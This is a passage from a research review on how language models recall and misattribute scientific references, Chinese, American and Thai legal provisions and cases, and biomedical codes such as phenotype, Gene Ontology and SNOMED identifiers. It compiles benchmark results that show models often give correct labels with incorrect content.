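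Scores below chance suggest that something about these references misled the models. The invalid ones had already got past authors and peer reviewers, and false references can become familiar through repetition. The researchers found one incorrect title, "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", in 16 papers, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations of it. A model trained on those papers could have learned the wrong title as well as a correct one.

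Such errors are still uncommon in print. Of 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences in AI and computer security, 1.07% contained at least one invalid reference. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

Databases provide a better check than a model's judgement. In the BibTeX study, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3% when the models revised their answers against publishers' records. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, includes models with tools that look up DOIs and search several databases. These tools can confirm that a paper exists and correct its details, but the records they return contain only titles, authors, venues, years and DOIs, so they can't show whether the paper supports a claim.

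### Whether the source supports the sentence

The results so far in this section all concern parts of the label. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked the model for references to support 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines, and 49.34% of the references were fully correct. They call this an upper bound on reliability, because a fully correct reference may still not support the recommendation.

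*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions, collects models' answers and sources, and uses a language model to judge whether the sources support the answers. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements.

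Whole answers fail more often than single statements because one unsupported statement is enough for an answer to fail. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with two statements is fully supported 49% of the time and one with five statements 17% of the time.

The automated judge makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to account for all the unsupported statements. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors on 88% of judgements. If the same rate applied to GPT-4o's answers and every disagreement were a false alarm, about 18% of statements would still lack support.

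### Research agents

Research agents search the web repeatedly and write long reports with links to their sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. For each cited claim, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same subject, and whether it supported the claim. They used language models for the last two checks.

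| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim | Relevant page, unsupported claim (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

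The last column is the share of claims with relevant pages minus the share of supported claims. This is the minimum share of claims that would pass a check of the link and subject but fail a check of the content. It was nearly half for GPT-5.4.

The scoring was strict, failing a claim if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the judge uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had none. Some of those sentences may have been the agent's own comments or relied on another source.

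Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which sources supported 78% of the cited claims from OpenAI's research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference in rates. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

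A 2025 study by Salesforce researchers, described in *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, found that search tools left between a quarter and almost half of their claims unsupported. One research agent left 97.5% unsupported. These rates vary too much for any one of them to represent research agents in general, but even the lower rates would leave many unsupported claims in a long report.

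When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of times an agent could use its tools from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked, and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers think the models had too much information to combine accurately. Longer searches may also have produced longer passages, with more uncited sentences for the software to assign to each source.

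Dividing work among agents may also introduce errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which some agents read sources and write short notes, and another agent writes the report. The writer also receives a list of verified web addresses and, according to the study's guidelines, may take information from the titles on that list. A claim can therefore go wrong when an agent summarises the source, or when the writer paraphrases that summary or guesses the content from a title.

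The tests of agents show that models often give correct labels with incorrect content, even when they can read the source. Because the agents had that access, these results don't show that models remember references better than findings. Testing that would require asking models without search for both the reference and the main finding of the same papers, which none of the studies above did.

### What can be wrong when every reference exists

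All of GPT-5.4's links worked in the test by Onweller and colleagues, so eliminating invented references would not have improved its results. The remaining problems concern whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real clinical trial. The trial may have measured blood pressure instead of strokes, found that the drug reduced the risk by only a tenth, or found no benefit at all.

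Even if the trial reported that the drug halved the risk, it could be a poor basis for advice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The trial might have included only people who had already had a stroke, while the user is a healthy 40-year-old. It might also be small or out of date. A reader would need to open the trial report to find this out, and may need medical knowledge to see why it matters.

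## Laws and court cases: the number against the text

Statutes allow a more direct test than scientific papers do. Every article of a law has an official number and text, so researchers can give a model either one and ask for the other. Court cases allow a less direct test because readers have to work out what a case decided from the judges' opinion, but researchers can still ask about a case's labels and content separately.

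### Chinese statutes in both directions

Xu and colleagues collected all 306 of China's national statutes, in 424 versions because legislators had revised some of them. They divided the articles into paragraphs and subparagraphs, which Chinese courts often cite, producing 64,849 entries. They tested ten general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025.

In the label-to-content task, the model received the name and date of a law and the number of a provision, and had to recite the provision's text. In the content-to-label task, it received the text and the law's name and year, and had to give the provision's number. Because the prompt named the law, the second task tested only whether the model could place a provision within it.

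Most models did badly at this. Doubao-1.5-Pro found the right article 58.8% of the time and two DeepSeek models came close, but the fourth-best model scored only 24.1%. The other six, all American, scored lower. One of them, OpenAI's o1, often declined to answer, which counted as an error.

| Model | Right article number, given the text | Rank in reciting the text, by BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 58.8% | 1 |
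| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 24.1% | 3 |

Finding the right article and reciting its text are partly separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1 found the right article more than twice as often as Qwen, yet Qwen was better at reciting. Doubao and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equally good at finding articles, but Doubao's BLEU score for recitation was 0.451 and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.253. Across all ten models, those that found more articles tended to recite better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation between recitation and finding the exact subparagraph was only 0.42. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that a model can find the right clause without being able to quote it, but with ten models, a correlation of 0.42 could easily be due to chance.

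These results don't show whether models recall numbers better than text, because similarity scores and percentages of correct answers measure different things. Even the similarity scores are hard to reconcile with each other. Doubao's recitations needed an average of 47.8 single-character changes to match the official text, which the researchers describe as roughly one error in eleven characters. At that error rate, ROUGE-L would normally be about 0.9, but Doubao scored 0.555. A fair comparison would need to report the share of provisions that the model recites correctly by a stated standard, and allow for lucky guesses at the number.

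### Errors in reciting statutes

Xu and colleagues also describe the mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 made when reciting. The fabricated Article 48 at the start of this report is the most extreme. In most of their other examples, the model wrote genuine legal text, but some of it was in the wrong place or slightly altered:

| Provision requested | What DeepSeek-R1 wrote |
|---|---|
| Road Traffic Safety Law, Article 63, on what pedestrians must not do | All of Article 62, on where pedestrians must cross, and then the correct text |
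| Advertising Law, Article 45, on the duty of venues and websites to stop illegal advertisements | The correct text, and then fines from Article 64 |
| Criminal Procedure Law, Article 172, on bringing a prosecution | The correct text, and then altered passages from Article 234 |
| Patent Law, Article 20, paragraph 1, on confidentiality reviews | Nearly the correct text, but with "specific measures" in place of "procedures, time limits" |
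| Administrative Litigation Law, Article 25, paragraph 3 | Paragraph 4 |

In the first three examples, the answer contains all of the correct text, so the model had learned the wording but not where the article begins or ends. A lawyer could still be misled into citing Article 45 for a fine it does not impose. The changes to the Criminal Procedure Law are more serious. Article 234 sends certain seized property to the state treasury, but the model's version sends it to the court.

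Outdated text is another common problem in law, because an article can keep its number when its content changes. When Xu and colleagues asked Doubao, with web search, for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as it stood in June 2017, it gave the 1989 text of Article 11, which a 2014 revision had moved to Article 12.

The training data probably encourage such errors, since court decisions still discuss old versions of a law long after legislators have changed it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cited at least one provision that had since been amended or repealed. Training data that included those decisions would pair the same section number with different rules.

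DeepSeek-R1 also refused to recite some public laws. In one case it gave a July 2024 knowledge cutoff as the reason it could not provide a law from April 2024. Xu and colleagues give examples of each kind of error but no counts, so it isn't clear which is most common.

### Well-organised answers with weaker law

The same ten models also analysed 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance for other courts. Each model received the facts, the outcome and a question about the central dispute, and had to explain the legal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the answers. It gave each an overall rating out of 100 and graded five qualities as good, normal or bad, which the researchers converted to marks of 20, 10 or 0. These are the averages for six of the models:

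| Model | Overall rating | Knowledge | Structure | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 54.87 | 9.81 | 14.26 | 14.93 |
| GPT-4o | 65.81 | 13.55 | 16.45 | 17.30 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 71.52 | 14.19 | 18.90 | 18.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.02 | 15.99 | 19.48 | 19.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.48 | 16.97 | 19.58 | 19.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.77 | 18.48 | 19.95 | 19.70 |

All ten models got higher marks for structure and clarity than for knowledge. The gap between structure and knowledge averaged 3.9 points in the five models with the lowest overall ratings and 2.2 points in the other five, partly because the best models were close to the maximum on everything, which left little room for a gap.

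This is evidence that models learn to write like lawyers before they learn the law, much as they learn a citation's format before its details. It doesn't show that they recall article numbers better than rules, because the knowledge score covered both the provisions an answer cited and its explanation of them.

The judge was also one of the models under test, and it rated its own answers highest. However, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the models in the same order as judge, and automated ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of legal experts on a sample of 20 cases. DeepSeek-R1 also gave every model higher scores for structure than for knowledge. Its averages include many round numbers, such as 0.00 and 10.00, which suggests that it scored individual qualities in only a few answers.

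Doubao was the best of the ten models at reciting statutes and finding article numbers but ranked seventh at analysing cases, so recall alone is not enough to judge a model by.

### American cases, from the court to the holding

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2) about American federal cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court and asked each model more than 200,000 questions. On questions whose answers the researchers could look up, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

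The 14 kinds of question ran from details printed at the top of a decision to its holding, the legal principle that later courts take from it. Errors generally increased along the way:

| Question about a case | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Fewest errors |
| Which court decided it, what is its citation, and who wrote the opinion? | More errors |
| Did the court affirm or reverse, and what is a quotation from the opinion? | Many more errors |
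| How did the case reach this court? | Contradictory answers at least 49% of the time |
| What was the central legal question? | Contradictory answers at least 59% of the time |
| What was the holding? | Contradictory answers at least 63% of the time |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that models recall labels better than content, because the easiest questions were easy for reasons other than memory. All the cases in the existence test were real, and the models tended to answer "yes" about any case, including invented ones. The question about the court included a citation, which narrowed the options. *U.S. Reports* contains only Supreme Court decisions, so a model that recognised the series could name the court. For a district court case, the model still had to choose among 94 courts.

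Dahl and colleagues also used a different method for the questions at the bottom of the table. No database records the holding of every case in a form that software can check, so they asked each of these questions twice and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. They treat the results as lower bounds, because a model that makes the same mistake twice doesn't contradict itself. But one of two contradictory answers may be right, so if 63% of pairs contradict each other, only about 32% of the individual answers are certain to be wrong. The true figure is probably higher, but the rates for holdings can't be compared directly with those for courts and authors.

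Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the study without GPT-4, gives a figure of at least 75% for holdings.

The categories also don't exactly match the difference between labels and content. The group with many more errors included two questions with short answers: the year a later decision overruled the case, and the name of any earlier case the opinion cites. Like quotations, these answers don't appear at the top of the decision. Where a detail appears and how often other documents repeat it may therefore matter more than whether it is a label.

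The effect of a case's prominence fits this explanation. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by PageRank, a measure that gives a case more weight if other important cases cite it. Errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile for every model except Llama 2. Errors were least common for Supreme Court cases, more common for appeal court cases, and most common for district court cases. The federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., is an exception. Lawyers regard it as especially influential, but its cases had the most errors of any appeal court's.

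These results combine many kinds of question, so they don't show whether recall of labels and recall of content depend equally on a case's prominence. If recall of labels depends less on prominence, a model should still be able to name the court and the opinion's author in cases too obscure for it to state the holding accurately. Plotting accuracy against prominence separately for each kind of question would test this.

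### Legal research tools that cite real cases

Lawyers often use research tools that find cases in a database and pass them to a language model. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked three of these tools 202 legal questions in spring 2024 and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

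| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

Answers counted as incomplete if they declined to respond, missed the question or lacked citations. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because most of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's rate may be high partly because its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for mistakes.

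Magesh and colleagues use a separate category, "misgrounded", for a correct statement with a citation that does not support it. Their example is an answer that correctly describes the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. If the statement is false, the answer counts as incorrect instead, so many answers with real citations and false descriptions fall outside this category.

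None of the ten Westlaw errors the researchers print involves an invented case. In one, the tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. In another, it attributed a company's promise about intellectual property to the court, which had only described the promise. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, but left out that the court had struck down the law in that case.

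The publisher of Lexis+ AI advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider errors that come with real citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice the error. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test of methods for detecting legal errors, warns that an answer can attribute a legal standard to the wrong case and still sound plausible.

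The tools failed for different reasons. Poor search results contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. In 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, the model made a reasoning error, often misreporting what a text meant even though retrieval had supplied the right label and text.

### What has changed by 2026

Newer studies use different questions and scoring, so they don't give a single rate of improvement. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on the European Union's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. The best system used GPT-5. On the regulation, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Its answers averaged 17.9 claims, so even a low error rate per claim affected many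 answers.

Das and colleagues report that, on the civil code, 8.3% of the same system's answers contained an unsupported claim and 16.6% contained a claim that the evidence contradicted. By their definitions, contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones, so at least one figure must be wrong or rest on a different comparison. Systems that used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse, with unsupported claims in up to 48.3% of answers.

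Newer models don't always cite more reliably. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker shows that the problem persists in practice, but the high count for 2026 may come from wider use and better detection as much as from the models.

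The Thai benchmark has the most recent results. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues reported how 33 models answered questions about 500 court cases. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Weaker models still invent many. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

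A model can cite a real section that is the wrong one for the case. The researchers compared each answer's citations with the court's using F1, which combines the share of the model's citations that the court also relied on with the share of the court's citations that the model found. If a court relied on four sections and a model cites eight, including three of those four, the shares are 3/8 and 3/4, and F1 is 0.5. When answering from memory, most of the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60.

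Consecutive numbering also makes it easy to cite a section that exists. This may be why 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, while only 18% cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

The best models did better on content than these F1 scores might suggest. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the official standard for the Thai bar examination, which covers the verdict, the reasoning and the law applied. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with a search tool. A model can explain a legal result well while citing different sections than the court did, often because it adds related ones. These additions lower F1 but have little effect on the examination score.

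Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested what happens when the section number is right but the text is wrong. In one case, a woman died and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the relevant section did not list siblings among heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. A model given the 2014 text agreed with the court, but when given the current text under the same section number, it concluded that the sister should receive the money.

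The researchers repeated this comparison with 13 open models on 759 cases that relied on amended sections. Where the amendment changed only the wording, using the outdated or newer text did not affect the scores. In the 428 cases where the amendment changed the rule, the wrong version lowered the examination score by 0.45 points out of 10 and F1 by 0.04 out of 1.

They conclude that the error hardly affects F1. As shares of the full scales, though, the two losses are almost equal, at 4.5% and 4%. Relative to the models' average scores with the correct text across the whole benchmark, the loss is about 13% for the examination score and 5% for F1, so there is a real difference, but it is smaller than it looks in the raw numbers. F1 could not have measured the error directly, because it compares section numbers, and both versions of the text have the same number.

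## Codes that carry no meaning: a test of the claim

Lawyers cite important section numbers so often that the best models now rarely invent one. Most medical codes are repeated far less often, and a model can't work out a code from what it stands for. These codes are the strongest evidence against the idea that models recall labels better than content.

### The same pairs in both directions

Besides phenotype codes, Pericharla and colleagues asked GPT-4o in both directions about 600 Gene Ontology entries and 600 human genes. Each gene has a symbol and a register number, so they could compare two kinds of label on the same genes. Answers had to match exactly.

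| Label | Gives the label for a term | Gives the term for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotype code (HP:0001337) | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gene Ontology code (GO:0005634) | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| Gene register number (HGNC:11998) | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Gene symbol (TP53) | 98.7% | 89.8% |

GPT-4o recalls arbitrary codes badly, as theory predicts, but it is better at producing a code than at stating what one means. A chatbot's writing a correct code in one patient's record is therefore no evidence that it could interpret the same code in another's.

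The two rows for genes cover the same genes and names, so comparing them shows how much the kind of label matters. Unlike register numbers, symbols hint at the gene's name, and biologists use them far more often. In PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, the average symbol in the sample appeared about 9,300 times and the average register number once. The scores alone can't show which of these advantages matters more.

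### What extra training taught a small model

Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to find out whether a model could learn the codes. They trained a separate copy for each vocabulary and direction on 600 pairs. Each pair appeared in five wordings, and each copy went through the data 20 times, so it was trained on every pair 100 times. They then tested each copy on its 600 training pairs and on 600 others from the same vocabulary.

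| Task | Trained pairs, before and after | Other pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Term to phenotype code | 0.5% → 21.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Phenotype code to term | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Term to Gene Ontology code | 1.0% → 43.7% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
| Gene Ontology code to term | 0.2% → 5.8% | 1.8% → 0.7% |
| Gene name to register number | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% → 98.8% | 83.5% → 87.4% |
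| Symbol to gene name | 45.8% → 96.0% | 48.9% → 69.9% |

For pairs outside the training data, the model improved noticeably only on gene symbols. These often abbreviate gene names, so practice with some genes can help with others, whereas learning that HP:0001337 means tremor doesn't help a model with the code for seizures. Pericharla and colleagues looked for this connection in the lists of numbers that the original model uses to represent each string. The list for a gene's name was more similar to the list for its own symbol than to those for other genes' symbols, but terms and their arbitrary codes showed no such match. The researchers describe the difference as modest.

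The 21-point gain in naming genes from their symbols may also have a simpler cause. Exact matching gives credit only for the official name. After seeing 600 official names, the model may have learned their style and started to get credit for genes it already knew.

Pericharla and colleagues' model had not learned most of the arbitrary codes after 100 exposures. Zhu and colleagues' GPT2-large, about a tenth of the size, could recite whole paragraphs after 100 passes through its data. The training method may account for some of the difference. Pericharla and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, with a low learning rate, so their results don't show that a model of this size can't learn 600 codes.

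Earlier exposure seems to have helped the model learn codes during fine-tuning. The phenotype codes it learned appeared 2.5 times on average in PubMed Central, compared with 0.6 times for those it failed to learn. For Gene Ontology codes, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened links that were already present but too weak to produce an answer.

The model's failure to learn phenotype codes in the reverse direction is harder to explain. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that word order in the original training data caused it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model could not expand a single phenotype code even after reverse training, in which the code came before the term 100 times.

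Codes may be poor prompts because they look so similar. HP:0001250 means seizure and HP:0001251 means ataxia, a loss of coordination. The words are easy to tell apart, but the codes differ by only one digit, and the model must distinguish that digit to retrieve the right term. Exact-match scoring also makes it harder to recall a term from its code, especially when the term is long.

### Familiar terms with unfamiliar codes

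A well-known term can have a code that rarely appears in print. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested whether a model's success depends on how often the term appears or how often the code does. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of all 18,988 phenotype terms and of 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell.

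| | Phenotypes | Parts of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Average appearances of the term in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average appearances of the code | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Correct codes, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct codes, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |

The phenotype terms appeared about eight times as often as the cell terms, but their codes appeared only a ninth as often, and both models did worse on the phenotype terms. Within each vocabulary, too, the best predictors of a correct answer included how often the code appeared in papers and how often curators had used it to describe a disease or protein. This supports a hypothesis from an earlier test of GPT-4, *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024), that models map terms to codes more accurately when the codes are common in the biomedical literature.

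Many codes have almost no record of use. Curators had never used 40.4% of the phenotype terms to describe a disease, and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% of these. Curators had never used 54.4% of the cell terms to describe a protein, and the models were right for 0.4% of those. If we leave out the unused phenotype terms, GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 8.8% to about 15%, which is still low.

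Hier and colleagues found that models were more likely to get a phenotype code right if it began with three zeros, even after accounting for how often curators used the code. They suggest that models split these codes into tokens more predictably. Low numbers may also belong to older terms, which have had more time to appear in training data. The same prefix made little difference in the Gene Ontology.

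### Real codes for the wrong things

Two older studies tested GPT-4 on a wider range of vocabularies. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* covered the Gene Ontology, Uberon (an anatomy vocabulary), the general knowledge base Wikidata, and the shorter codes in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 27,000 American billing codes from ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, the American versions of the disease classification, and from CPT, which covers medical procedures. Both studies gave the model a description and asked for the code.

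| Vocabulary | Correct codes, GPT-4 | Wrong answers that were real codes |
|---|---|---|
| CPT | 49.8% | 93.9% |
| ICD-9-CM | 45.9% | 97.1% |
| ICD-10, short codes | 37.5% | 69.8% |
| ICD-10-CM | 33.9% | 81.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 12.7% | 92.4% |
| Uberon | 1.3% | 84.1% |
| Wikidata | 0.7% | 84.9% |

In every vocabulary, most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes that mean something else. In the Gene Ontology, these made up about 81% of all its answers, and 7% were invented codes. Random digits would match a real Gene Ontology code less than once in 200 attempts. Even if GPT-4 had learned which ranges are in use, it had probably also memorised many codes without linking them to the right terms. This is a failure to recall the correct label, but also a case of knowing labels without their content.

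Some of the wrong codes were close to the right ones. In the Gene Ontology, GPT-4's wrong codes often belonged to terms that shared words with the right term. In the billing codes, its errors were most common after the first three characters. ICD codes become more specific with each character, so GPT-4 often had the right general category but the wrong diagnosis within it. ICD codes are therefore less arbitrary than phenotype codes, which may be one reason GPT-4 did better on them.

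Frequency mattered in both studies. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* sorted codes into 50 groups by the number of web pages that contained both the code and its name. The rank correlation between frequency and GPT-4's average accuracy in each group was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. Correlations between group averages are usually higher than those between individual items, but accuracy varied widely across the groups. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the groups with the most common Gene Ontology codes.

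Soroush and colleagues instead measured frequency by how often a New York hospital system had used each code in a year. In nearly all their analyses, models were more accurate on more common codes, shorter codes and codes with shorter descriptions. Accuracy was most strongly associated with frequency for ICD-9-CM and CPT, and with code length for ICD-10-CM. Length is hard to separate from meaning, because shorter ICD codes also stand for broader categories.

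When Soroush and colleagues sampled 200 codes from each system in proportion to their use, GPT-4's accuracy rose to between 75.5% and 83.5%. A hospital that tested the model on everyday cases would therefore get a much better impression of it than one that tested it on rare diagnoses.

Repeating a question can help identify codes that a model has not learned. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* found that answers tended to be correct if they stayed the same when the language of the question or the randomness of the model's output changed. Repeating the identical question with randomness turned off did not help, because the model usually gave the same answer whether it was right or wrong.

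### Codes with a built-in check

SNOMED CT is a large vocabulary that hospitals use to record symptoms, diseases and procedures. Its codes are arbitrary, according to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*. But unlike phenotype codes, they end in a *check digit*, which software calculates from the other digits to catch typing errors.

The method that LOINC, a vocabulary of laboratory tests, uses for its own codes is easier to follow. To find the check digit for 12345:

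1. Start from the right and take every other digit, which gives 5, 3 and 1. Read them as 531 and double it to get 1062.
2. Add the digits of 1062 to the two digits left over, 4 and 2. The total is 15.
3. Subtract 15 from the next multiple of ten, 20. The check digit is 5, so the full code is 12345-5.

If someone types 12346-5 by mistake, the same calculation gives 3 instead of 5, and software can reject the code without looking it up. However, LOINC lists 14 genuine codes whose check digits are wrong. SNOMED uses a more complicated calculation, the Verhoeff method. It catches more of the common typing errors than two older methods, according to SNOMED International's *Check digit*.

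A check digit is part of a code's format, but a model can't easily imitate it because the digit depends on all the others. A model that has memorised a code gets the check digit right along with the rest, but if it makes up the code, it has about a one-in-ten chance of getting the check digit right.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 by giving them hospital discharge summaries and asking for the SNOMED codes of the medical phrases in them. Without retrieval, between 18.7% and 54.5% of the distinct codes the models produced were invalid, meaning they broke SNOMED's rules and could never be real codes. In most settings, more than 99% of the invalid codes had a wrong check digit.

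These percentages count each code once, however often a model repeated it. With repeats included, between 11% and 19% of the codes in the output did not exist. This rate is lower because the models repeated common real codes many times, while most of the invented ones appeared only once or twice.

Born and colleagues' tables imply that 96–99% of the nonexistent codes were invalid, although their conclusion states that about a third were. If the models had chosen digits at random, we would expect 90%. One possible reason for the higher share is that the models often recalled a real code with one digit wrong, an error that the Verhoeff method always detects.

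GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from the wrong vocabulary. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it gave 787-2, which is a correct code in LOINC, but also 33728-7, which is LOINC's code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Between 3% and 5% of the models' distinct codes were real SNOMED codes that had since become inactive.

### Why frequency seemed not to matter

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. A correlation of −1 would mean that invention fell in perfect proportion as concepts became more common. This result seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the difference has several possible explanations.

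They estimated frequency by running their own software on 100,000 discharge summaries. A concept can be common in hospital notes while its code is rare in training data. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mainly abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which doctors routinely write without the SNOMED code. Hier and colleagues' results suggest that how often the code appears matters more than how often the term does.

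This can't be the full explanation, because Soroush and colleagues also counted frequency in hospital records and did find an effect. But they measured whether the code was correct, while Born and colleagues measured whether it existed, so a real code for the wrong disease counts as a success by Born's measure. If rare concepts mostly lead to errors of that kind, accuracy could fall sharply with little change in how often models invent codes.

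The choice of statistic may also have hidden an effect. Soroush and colleagues used the logarithm of each count, which keeps a few very common codes from dominating the result, but Born and colleagues do not mention doing this. Half the concepts in their data also appeared at most two or three times, so the rate of invention for each of these is a rough estimate.

### Valid codes that are still wrong

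In one version of the test, Born and colleagues marked the phrases for the models, which only had to supply a code for each:

| Model | Correct code | Real code, marked wrong | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |

When Claude Opus 4.6 gave a code that exists, the code was correct only 52% of the time. The instructions required exactly one code for every phrase, so a model that did not know a code had to guess.

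Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. In this version, the models picked out the medical phrases, a search tool found five candidate concepts for each phrase, and the models chose among them. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and each Claude model invented one. But precision, the share of answers that matched the reference annotations, was only 16–20%.

The low precision is partly due to the search tool, which compared each phrase with the formal names of concepts. An abbreviation such as "RDW" may not resemble the right name, and the model could not choose the correct concept if it was not among the five candidates. The paper also reports precision of 68–72% for a similar task without retrieval, but the two figures probably do not measure the same thing. All three models scored higher with retrieval on another measure, which compares the stretches of text that the model and the reference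 assign to each concept.

A more general reason for caution about the accuracy figures is that the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and used that system to revise the reference annotations. They acknowledge that this favours their product, which scored 87.8% on the marked phrases, and present its score as an upper bound.

The revision sometimes replaced one reasonable code with another. In one summary, it changed the code for creatinine from "Creatinine measurement" to "Creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that gave the original code would now get no credit. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, the retrieval scores of all three models rose by about 30 points, so many of the "wrong" codes were probably close. The revision doesn't affect the figures for invalid codes, because a check digit can be verified without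 the annotations.

### Trial numbers that models do remember

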